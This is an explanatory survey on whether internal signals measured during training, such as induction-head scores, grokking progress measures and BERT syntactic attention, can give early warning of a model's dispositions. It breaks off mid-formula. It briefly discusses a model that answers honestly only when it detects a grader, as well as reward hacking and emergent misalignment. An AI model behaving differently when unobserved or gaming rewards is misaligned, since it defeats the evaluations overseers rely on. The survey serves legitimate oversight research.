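# Detecting when dispositions form during training from signals inside the model

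## Background: dispositions, checkpoints and internal signals

A neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its parameters in many small steps. Along with skills, it acquires tendencies, such as agreeing with the user, telling unwelcome truths or pursuing whatever earns reward. A tendency that holds across many situations is called a disposition. Developers mostly look for dispositions by testing a model's answers, either at intervals during training or after it ends. A smaller body of research tries to find them earlier by measuring quantities inside the network during training. Researchers hope to catch a disposition such as deceptiveness as it forms, when a developer can still change the data, go back to an earlier version of the model or stop the run.

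### What training changes and what researchers can measure

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, billions of numbers in a large model, determine how it computes those probabilities from the text. At each training step, an algorithm runs the model on a batch of text, computes an error score called the loss, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. In pretraining, the long first stage, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Later, fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, and the algorithm makes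 the well-rewarded ones more likely.

Training loss usually falls smoothly, but it is an average over all tokens and can hide sudden changes on a few of them. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1 over a few hundred steps, the average falls by only 0.004. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a method that groups examples by how their individual losses change during training. The method found concepts that a model had learned abruptly, at identifiable points in training, with no matching abrupt change in the total loss.

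To go back over a run in this way, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at particular steps. They can run behavioural tests on each checkpoint by giving the model prompts and scoring its answers. They can also examine the parameters themselves and the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the previous layer's output as the model processes a prompt. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed at a given checkpoint, the activations depend on the prompt. An internal signal is any quantity that researchers compute from the parameters or activations rather than from the model's answers.

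A common internal signal comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the main weakness of probes is that they can succeed on information the model carries but never uses. To test for causes, researchers can use ablation, where they remove or zero part of the network and see what stops working. They can also use activation patching. For example, they store an activation while the model reads a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, then write it over the matching activation while the model reads about the Colosseum. If the model's answer for the Colosseum's location changes from Rome to Paris, that part of the network has a causal role in producing the answer.

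Even a clean ablation establishes only what the behaviour depends on at one checkpoint. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have to interfere with training itself to test the stronger claim that the behaviour appeared because the ablated part formed. They also note that the network's internal representations drift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint tends to get worse at others, which makes a signal harder to follow over time.

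### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it has several options. For example, a model may be able to write a persuasive lie but hardly ever write one. A single success proves a capability, but a disposition is a pattern across situations, and testers can only sample those situations. The sample may miss the ones that matter most.

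In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) built a small environment where the difference is easy to see. Their agents move through mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. Each maze contains one goal object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1, and every other move gives −0.1.

Two agents might both reach the red cross every time, one because it is red and the other because it is a cross. They will score identically in every maze where the only object is a red cross. In a maze with a red ring and a black cross, the first agent will walk to the ring and the second to the cross. "Motive" here means only the feature of the situation that the behaviour follows.

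This pair of agents is an illustration, but Brown and Young trained agents that did have such preferences. They trained 108 agents, some on one object and most on two objects in sequence, with 3 million steps for each object. They then let every agent choose between two objects, in 276 different pairings with 100 episodes each. The choices were orderly, although nothing in training addressed them. A simple model gives each object a single score and sets the probability of choosing A over B to σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held out from the fit. Shape tended to matter more than colour. The features an agent came to prefer in the first stage remained preferred through the second, even when the second goal had none of them. So two agents that both finish training on red crosses, one after blue rings and the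 other after black diamonds, may do equally well at their final task but choose differently between other objects.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal there. The intended disposition either did not carry over to the new setting or was never there.

The ambiguity is harder to resolve with language models. One model may answer honestly in a test because it tends towards honesty, and another because honest answers score well in anything that resembles a test. Their transcripts match, and the models behave differently only when the second detects no sign of a grader, which is the situation testers have most trouble staging. This is the basic reason to look for evidence inside the network.

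### From stages of development to motives

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs, has mostly examined finished models. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) proposed studying how a network's parts form during training. Its working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in phase changes, short stretches of training in which the network's internal organisation shifts, to make these the natural units of study. A leading example of such structure was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue repeated sequences. If structure does form in stages, researchers can use a suitable statistic to detect when a stage begins and can trace the change to a subset of the weights.

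In the modest version of the safety plan, evaluators would use a detected change to decide which checkpoint and which part of the network to examine. In the ambitious version, developers would intervene to prevent "misaligned values or dangerous capabilities (like deceptiveness)" from forming, or abort the run. That wording groups values with capabilities, as if one method would work for both. None of the post's examples of training-time transitions was a disposition. They included induction heads, the chess knowledge of the game-playing system AlphaZero and the stepwise learning of image representations.

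The agenda is based on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function. The theory deals with the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the data so far. As data accumulate, fit matters more relative to complexity, so the posterior can undergo a phase transition, jumping to a region of parameter space that is more complex but fits better. The theory also supplies a measure of that complexity, which later experiments estimate as the local learning coefficient. A training run, however, follows a single path through parameter space, and Hoogland and colleagues concede that the scientific status of a phase transition along such a path is unclear. They conjecture that the two kinds of transition mostly coincide, since the geometry of the loss drives both.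 Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the post, listed this gap among the theory's missing pieces. She was also not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study.

The post lists several ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be "too infrequent", with almost everything important forming gradually, apart from a few large structures. They might also be "too frequent" to triage, "too large" to analyse without reinterpreting the whole network, or "too isolated" from one another to provide an understanding of the network as a whole. A warning system would miss dispositions as they formed if transitions were too infrequent, and would raise alarms constantly if they were too frequent.

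In the comments, the user johnswentworth argued that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. Between phase changes a model changes slowly, so an outside observer can see where its behaviour is heading and has time to react. Extrapolation fails at a phase change, so these are the moments safety work most needs to detect, even if a model learned only a small share of what it knows during them.

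The argument seems right about sudden changes, but it also depends on slow changes being visible in the agent's behavior. In the maze, an agent's preference for red over crosses could grow over a million steps without changing any of its scores on red-cross mazes. If no test measures what is changing, a slow change gives the developer no more warning than a sudden one.

Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, said in the same thread that training and test performance lag behind phase transitions. He added that the theory's complexity measure had moved earlier in the few small cases tried so far, but he did not know whether this internal signal moved early enough to catch structure as it starts to form.

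Later proposals widened the question from circuits to behaviour and motives. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, whereas the usual question is why a finished model gave a certain output. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before a training run ends, redirect a run that is heading toward a bad outcome, and eventually design training that reliably produces desired properties.

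Brown and Young model how the motive itself develops. They describe an agent by ten hidden variables, the same as the number of colours and shapes in their mazes, and simulate how training for a given goal would change those variables. With 57 fitted constants shared across 298 agents, the method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried. A version fitted only on agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. The method uses only the training history, so it yields no internal signal, but it gives an explicit account of how a motive might build up, which most work on internal signals lacks. The evidence so far comes from one small image-reading network in coloured mazes, with a single random seed per agent.

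### Jumps that come from the metric

Much of the interest in sudden change goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

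Suppose a task has an answer of L tokens and gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors at different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. Independence does not really hold, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but the approximation reproduces the published curves well. The values for a ten-token answer are as follows.

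| Probability that a token is right | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

The model improves by the same amount with each row, and the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. But exact match stays near zero for the first half of the rows, then climbs to 0.35. A small test makes this rise look even sharper. At p = 0.6, a model given 100 questions will more often than not get none right, and a reader of the results would conclude that the ability was absent.

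Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps in accuracy disappeared when they counted incorrect tokens instead. The jumps also shrank on the original metric once there were enough test questions to register low scores. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

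The reply covers many cases, but probably not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the claimed abilities disappear. It also notes that part of the BIG-Bench analysis used a notably strict threshold for calling a result emergent, which would tend to make emergence look rarer. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reports of emergence, but they cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations within single training runs. They add that a sharp change in the total can come from many components that each develop slowly.

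Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas a monitor compares one model with itself at successive steps, but the same arithmetic applies. This matters for claims about lead time, the number of steps by which a signal comes before the behaviour. In the table, when per-token accuracy has risen halfway from 0.5 to 0.9, exact match has reached only a twelfth of its final value. Any smooth internal quantity that kept pace with per-token accuracy would therefore seem to give early warning of exact match, but the warning would come no earlier than one from a more sensitive behavioural test. A fair test of lead time compares the internal signal with the most sensitive measure of behaviour that researchers can construct.

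### Why a disposition might form gradually

Dispositions may fit the phase-change picture less well than capabilities do. A skill that depends on several parts working together may bring no benefit until the last part is in place, and then bring a lot. A tendency, by contrast, can be rewarded in proportion to its strength. A model that flatters its users slightly more often gets slightly more approval, so each training step can strengthen the tendency a little.

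In Brown and Young's model, an agent's liking for an object is a score that training changes in small increments, and the liking doesn't switch on at any single step. The second stage of training starts from the scores left by the first, which fits their finding that early preferences persist. But they measured preferences at the end of training, not during it, so gradual growth is an assumption of the model and not a direct observation.

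Behaviour can appear to change suddenly even when the score grows gradually. In their equations (ignoring a term that keeps choices somewhat random), training raises a goal's score v at a rate proportional to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), where σ(v) is the chance that the agent goes to the goal. That chance therefore rises at a rate proportional to the square of σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). It rises about 600 times as fast when the agent goes to the goal half the time as when it goes there 1% of the time. A tendency that starts rare would stay near zero for a long time and then quickly become dominant, without any internal reorganisation.

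Some dispositions may also require a capability the model doesn't have yet. A model cannot tailor its answers to a grader before it can recognise that there is one, and if it gained that ability abruptly, the disposition might follow quickly. So there is probably no general answer to whether dispositions form suddenly or gradually, and a monitor built only to detect jumps could miss those that form gradually.

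### Four questions about an internal signal

An internal signal is more useful if it appears before the behaviour, is specific to that behaviour, lets a developer tell what is forming, and carries over to other models. A signal could do well on one of these criteria and still be of little use because it does poorly on another.

Whether a signal counts as early warning depends on when researchers chose it as well as when it changed. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, meaning that researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a quantity from it and then compute that quantity on the saved checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't yet know what to look for and would have to fix the quantity and the alarm threshold in advance. Barez and colleagues found no published system that, at scale, monitors a run, intervenes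 when a signal crosses a threshold and then checks the result.

Comparison runs are needed to test whether a signal is specific to a disposition, because many things change inside a network during training and most of them are harmless. For example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. If a signal rises as this happens, a comparison run on good examples can show whether it rises there too. A false alarm in a large run is expensive, and after several of them developers would presumably start ignoring the signal.

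Detecting that something is forming is a different problem from identifying what it is. A general measure of complexity can detect a change that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned to match brackets or to mislead its users. A probe for deception has a label from the start, but someone has to think of deception beforehand and find examples of it. The label may still be wrong, because the probe might respond to the model's ability to represent deception, which it needs to understand novels, rather than to a tendency to deceive.

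Biderman and colleagues collect reasons for caution about generalising from one model to another. Even high-level findings can change with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a run, and a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into interpretable features, can also find different features when they start from different seeds. Barez and colleagues report, however, that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially. Agreement between seeds would not be enough for developers, because they would have to calibrate a signal on existing models, usually smaller ones, and then rely on it in a new run whose outcome is unknown.

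## Induction heads in language models

Researchers have probably tracked the formation of induction heads more closely than that of any other structure in language models. Induction heads let a model continue repeated sequences, which is a capability rather than a disposition. But researchers understand how they work and can detect them with a simple test, so they are a good first case for studying what an internal signal adds to the loss curve and behavioural tests.

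### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each token's position, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key from every earlier position, and copies information mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

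In a string of the form "A B … A", such as "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", two attention heads together raise the probability that the next token is B. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it copies in information about A, so B's position now contains the information that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. This query matches the information at B's position, so the induction head attends there and copies B, which raises B's probability as the next token.

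The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Since the second head needs the output of the first, an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit.

### An abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, while others also had MLPs, which process each position separately. A series of larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

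The first measurement was of in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. The score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the loss was at first less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. This gap grew to about 0.4 during a short window early in training and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. The final gap was roughly the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters.

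The second measurement was the prefix-matching score of each attention head. Olsson and colleagues showed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. The score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, which is where an induction head should attend. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on its knowledge of which words go together. To count as an induction head, a head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

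Induction heads appeared during the same period that in-context learning jumped, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training. The one-layer models did not develop induction heads or show the jump. The scores for induction heads and in-context learning are both continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

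The change also shows in single predictions. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### What is causal and what is only correlational

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

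k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and training sets α separately for each head. The mixed key at B already contains information about A, so the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head and can fit in one layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models with it developed in-context learning earlier than ordinary two-layer models. Barez and colleagues single out this test because it intervenes on the circuit's formation.

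Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time and measuring the in-context learning that remained. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training, which they treat as strong causal evidence. In small models with MLPs, the ablations show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but are weaker evidence that they account for most of it, because MLPs and attention can produce it jointly.

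Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the large models, so their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is correlational. The evidence is also coarse in time. They saved the small models every 50 steps but saved only about 15 snapshots of each large one, at step numbers that double each time. Most of the large models therefore have only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, inside the window when induction heads form. They also raise the possibility that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several products of the change, and the others might account for much of the improvement in in-context learning in larger models.

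### What the score adds to the bump in the loss

The training loss alone was enough to show that something was happening, and when. The loss normally falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, but in this window it briefly fell faster again, which left a small bump in the curve.

The prefix-matching score helps explain the bump in the loss. Researchers can use it to identify particular heads to ablate and to predict which tokens will become easier or harder for the model to predict. The loss alone would not distinguish this event from other irregularities, such as a spike in the loss of one six-layer model that Olsson and colleagues could not explain.

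The bump in the loss curve is visible because repetition is so common in ordinary text that induction heads affect a large share of all predictions. An internal measure would add much more information about a circuit that mattered only in rare situations. But researchers could define the measure for induction heads only because they had already worked out how these heads operate in two-layer models. It would not have detected an unfamiliar circuit that formed at the same time.

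The score is useful because it measures what a head does, whatever mechanism produces the behavior. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the position after that one. A detector built on the weights of the usual circuit could miss this mechanism.

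### Why gradual learning can look sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked what makes the change so abrupt. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on a small artificial task. The model received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model couldn't memorise them. For a long time it only guessed between the two labels in the sequence, with an accuracy of about 50%. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

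They used a method called clamping, which sets chosen activations to their correct values throughout training, so that the model only has to learn the rest. When they clamped everything involved in finding the right label, the model learned to copy it along a smooth curve with no plateau. By clamping other combinations they arrived at three interacting subcircuits:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
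- matching the query to the right key
- copying the label to the output

Singh and colleagues use a toy model to show how three smooth processes can produce a jump. Their model uses vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the output is the product abc, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then raises a at the rate bc(1 − abc). With all three numbers at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. With b and c clamped at 1 and a still at 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Each number grows slowly until the others have partly grown, and then all three speed up together.

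When each of the three numbers reaches 0.5, their product is only 0.125. A measure of one part would therefore seem to rise before the behaviour does, much as per-token accuracy rises before exact match. But it is unclear whether anyone could have found such a measure in advance. Singh and colleagues doubt that existing progress measures, which track quantities inside the network over training, would have uncovered these subcircuits.

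The training data do not seem to contain a trigger for induction heads either, so watching for an unusual batch would not have revealed the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over training, although the heads' scores rose sharply. Influential samples from early, middle or late training all helped when inserted into the window when the scores rose. The heads still developed when 95% of the samples in that window were masked.

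Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the process further, again on a task with items and labels. Their simplified two-layer transformer has 28D² parameters, where D is the length of the vectors that stand for items and labels, or about 115,000 parameters when D = 64. They proved that for any D, training changes the weights along only 19 independent directions, so 19 "pseudo-parameters" describe the whole run. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the full data distribution, and that the data look the same after any rotation of the vectors. Weights from ordinary training on random samples also had the predicted structure.

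Only three of the 19 coordinates became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the correct label, and the last outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three alone, the loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly earlier. They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order, and that the total time they take to emerge grows with the square of the context length. The three coordinates are therefore a complete internal signal for this one circuit, but nobody has comparable coordinates for a large model trained on ordinary text.

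Singh and colleagues show that ablating heads one at a time can understate their importance. Their model formed several induction heads that did the same job. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head barely changed it, yet the strongest head alone was enough for 98% accuracy.

### Whether the timing agrees across models

Much of the later work uses Pythia, a family of open models that come with many checkpoints from early in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. In all of them, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' accuracy on tasks demonstrated by a few examples in the prompt began to rise at about the same time, but kept rising gradually through the rest of training.

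Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples illustrate, appeared only around step 16,000 and grew slowly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites evidence that the model relies on these heads to learn from examples. So induction heads may explain the jump in Olsson and colleagues' score but not most of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

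Aoyama and colleagues also found a rule for the timing. They trained models with different batch sizes B (sequences per step) and context sizes C (tokens per sequence), and fitted the step at which the prefix-matching score starts to rise:

step = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Including the Pythia models, the data cover models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and observed onset, measured in tokens, was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, and runs with different random seeds agreed closely. These results are encouraging for developers who want to calibrate a signal on small models and use it on a large one.

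The formula predicts too early an onset for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained on about a million tokens per step, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. It gives an onset near 0.4 billion tokens, but they report the change at 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues trained on. The learning rate was also still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the formation of the heads.

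Longer contexts also make the onset earlier in this formula, but delay it in Muşat and colleagues' proof. This is probably because a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repetition to learn from, while extra length in the artificial task only adds distractors.

The order of events in training seems more stable than their timing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints, including some from Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. In every model, the predictions first followed the overall frequency of words, then moved towards the statistics of longer word sequences, after which the changes slowed. Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later. The study used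 only the models' outputs, so behaviour alone can reveal much about the phases of training.

### Signals before step 1,000

Two studies from 2026 report internal changes in Pythia before induction heads are clearly present. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured the participation ratio of single heads, the effective number of directions in which a head's output varies across many inputs. The ratio for the head that later became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head rose from 2.6 to 27 between steps 64 and 256. At step 512, this head still gave the correct token only about four times as much attention as other positions. By step 3,000, the next checkpoint in the series, it gave the correct token 172 times as much.

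Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in training tokens, but there was no measurement in between. Another table in the paper shows that some head in this model had already reached 125 at step 1,000. If it was the same head, the lead is at most fourfold. Xu also picked the heads from the finished model. The signal also rises in heads that end up doing other things, such as attending to the first token regardless of the text.

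Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, studied whole layers. For each document, they measured how far its activations are from those of other documents, relative to the spread of its own activations, and how many directions its activations vary in. As a document passes through the layers of a trained model, these two quantities settle in a small region. In most untrained networks, they drift away from it. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of later-layer states inside the region rose from almost zero at training step 256 to a large majority at step 512. The "inertia coefficient", which measures how much of one layer's shift carries over to the next, fell to near zero between the same steps.

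Song and colleagues liken this jump to the formation of induction heads, but they did not measure induction heads. The timing is consistent with their comparison. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, and with those values Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 390.

| Step in Pythia's training | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
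| 64 to 256 | Output of a future induction head varies in more directions (1B model) | Xu |
| 256 to 512 | Later-layer activations enter the region typical of trained models (1.4B model) | Song and colleagues |
| about 390 | Prefix matching should start to rise | Formula of Aoyama and colleagues |
| about 1,000 | Induction heads are present (seven models) | *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* |
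| about 16,000 | Function-vector heads appear (seven models) | *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* |

Much changes in the first thousand steps of any run, so similar timing is weak evidence that these are one event. Song and colleagues followed only one training run, and a steady change over 256 steps would look the same as a jump. Their first measure can also mislead by itself. Before any training, the later layers were already in the region, and only the inertia coefficient showed that the network was still untrained.

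Induction heads offer a fair test of lead time because the matching behaviour is easy to measure in more than one way. In an example run, Aoyama and colleagues compared the internal prefix-matching score with the model's ability to complete a repeated random sequence. Accuracy, which counts only first-choice answers, rose slightly later than the score. But the average rank of the correct token among all possible tokens improved at about the same time as the score, so most of the apparent lead time came from using accuracy, a less sensitive measure of behaviour.

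With more frequent checkpoints, a small lead may remain. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before repeated passages started to influence one another in the model's learning. That influence is also an internal quantity, so the result does not show that induction scores rise before behaviour changes.

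Xu's checkpoints also show that a monitor should not follow a fixed set of heads. In Pythia 1B and two other models of similar size, the first heads to meet the criterion for induction and the heads that met it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third of their combined total. In one model, the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern almost completely, while others took over. A monitor tied to the original heads would have shown the capability fading even though it persisted.

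### From continuing a pattern to having a tendency

Induction heads show that an internal measure can date the formation of a capability and identify the parts of the model responsible. In small models, experiments confirm that those parts produce the behaviour. The example is much less informative about dispositions, because the ability to repeat text and the tendency to do so are almost the same. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing repeated text wherever that helps prediction, so the ability appears in behaviour as soon as it forms. The mistake over "Mrs Potter" comes from applying this tendency where it doesn't fit. A model can be able to deceive without tending to do so, and a score for the deception circuit, if there is one, might track only the ability.

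Induction also has an unusually reliable test, because a model that completes a repeated string of random tokens has almost certainly used the earlier copy. An honest answer is much weaker evidence of an honest disposition, so it is harder to know what to check an internal signal of honesty against.

Olsson and colleagues hoped that studying this phase change would help with more dangerous ones. They mention that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, can appear abruptly. Their own models were trained only to predict text, with no reward to pursue. To build a comparable score for reward hacking, researchers would first need an account of how a model does it as explicit as the two steps from A to B.

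## Modular arithmetic and grammar: structure that forms before the behaviour

Induction heads appear at almost the same time as the behaviour they produce, so they give little early warning. In small networks trained on arithmetic, the gap between structure and behaviour can be much longer. These networks get every training example right early on but fail on examples they have not seen. Thousands of steps later, with no visible progress in between, they suddenly get nearly all the unseen examples right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

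### How a small network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one of these networks before its test accuracy rises. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Each training step, or epoch, used all the training pairs, and weight decay shrank the weights a little at every step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

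The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle:

1. The embedding turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets the frequency of the wave.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching sine.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

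With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves clearly separates it from the correct answer. This network used five key frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of them from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

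### What changes while test accuracy is flat

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to define two measures of progress. For both, they wrote the network's output scores over all pairs of numbers as a sum of waves.

Restricted loss is computed from only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the adding circuit improves. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with only those waves removed. A network that has memorised the pairs hardly uses the key frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. Excluded loss rises when the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers it previously got from memory.

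| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The circuit was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Test loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the gap. The memorised solution hid the circuit because it was still adding noise to the answers on new pairs. Late in the plateau, removing everything but the key frequencies would already have improved the network's performance on the test pairs. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised solution, which needs larger weights than the circuit.

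Excluded loss uses only training pairs, which the network answered correctly from early on. It detects a change in how the network gets its answers while the answers stay the same. A developer would need a measure like this to distinguish two models that give the same honest answers for different reasons.

The comparison runs support this reading of the measures. Without weight decay or another regulariser, the network never generalised, and excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay. Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. All of them finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but their circuits formed at different times.

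The long lead depends on unusual training conditions. The network generalised immediately when the training set contained at least 60% of the pairs, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised by epoch 40,000. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step. Its training and test losses fell together, though still in sudden drops. Pretraining on large amounts of mostly new text is closer to this case, so a similar lead is unlikely there. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset may be closer to the grokking setup.

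### Attention to grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change that came before a behavioural one in a model trained on ordinary text. They trained BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", for example, one head might attend from the object "nests" to its verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they derive the grammatical links in a sentence from the attention weights and compute the share of words linked to the right word (the unlabelled attachment score).

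Their behavioural test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, the training loss fell steeply. The attachment score rose sharply as this fall began, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply only after the attachment score had levelled off. All three random seeds showed this order, and the sudden changes remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics.

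The attachment score rose before the grammatical ability appeared, but the loss began to drop when the score began to rise. A developer watching only the loss would have known just as early that something was changing, but not that the change involved grammar. The score is less useful for comparing models, because the strength of the structure did not correlate with ability across seeds.

### Suppressing the structure during training

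Chen and colleagues also interfered with the structure as it formed, which is stronger evidence than an ablation on a finished model. They changed the training loss to

L = L₀ + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

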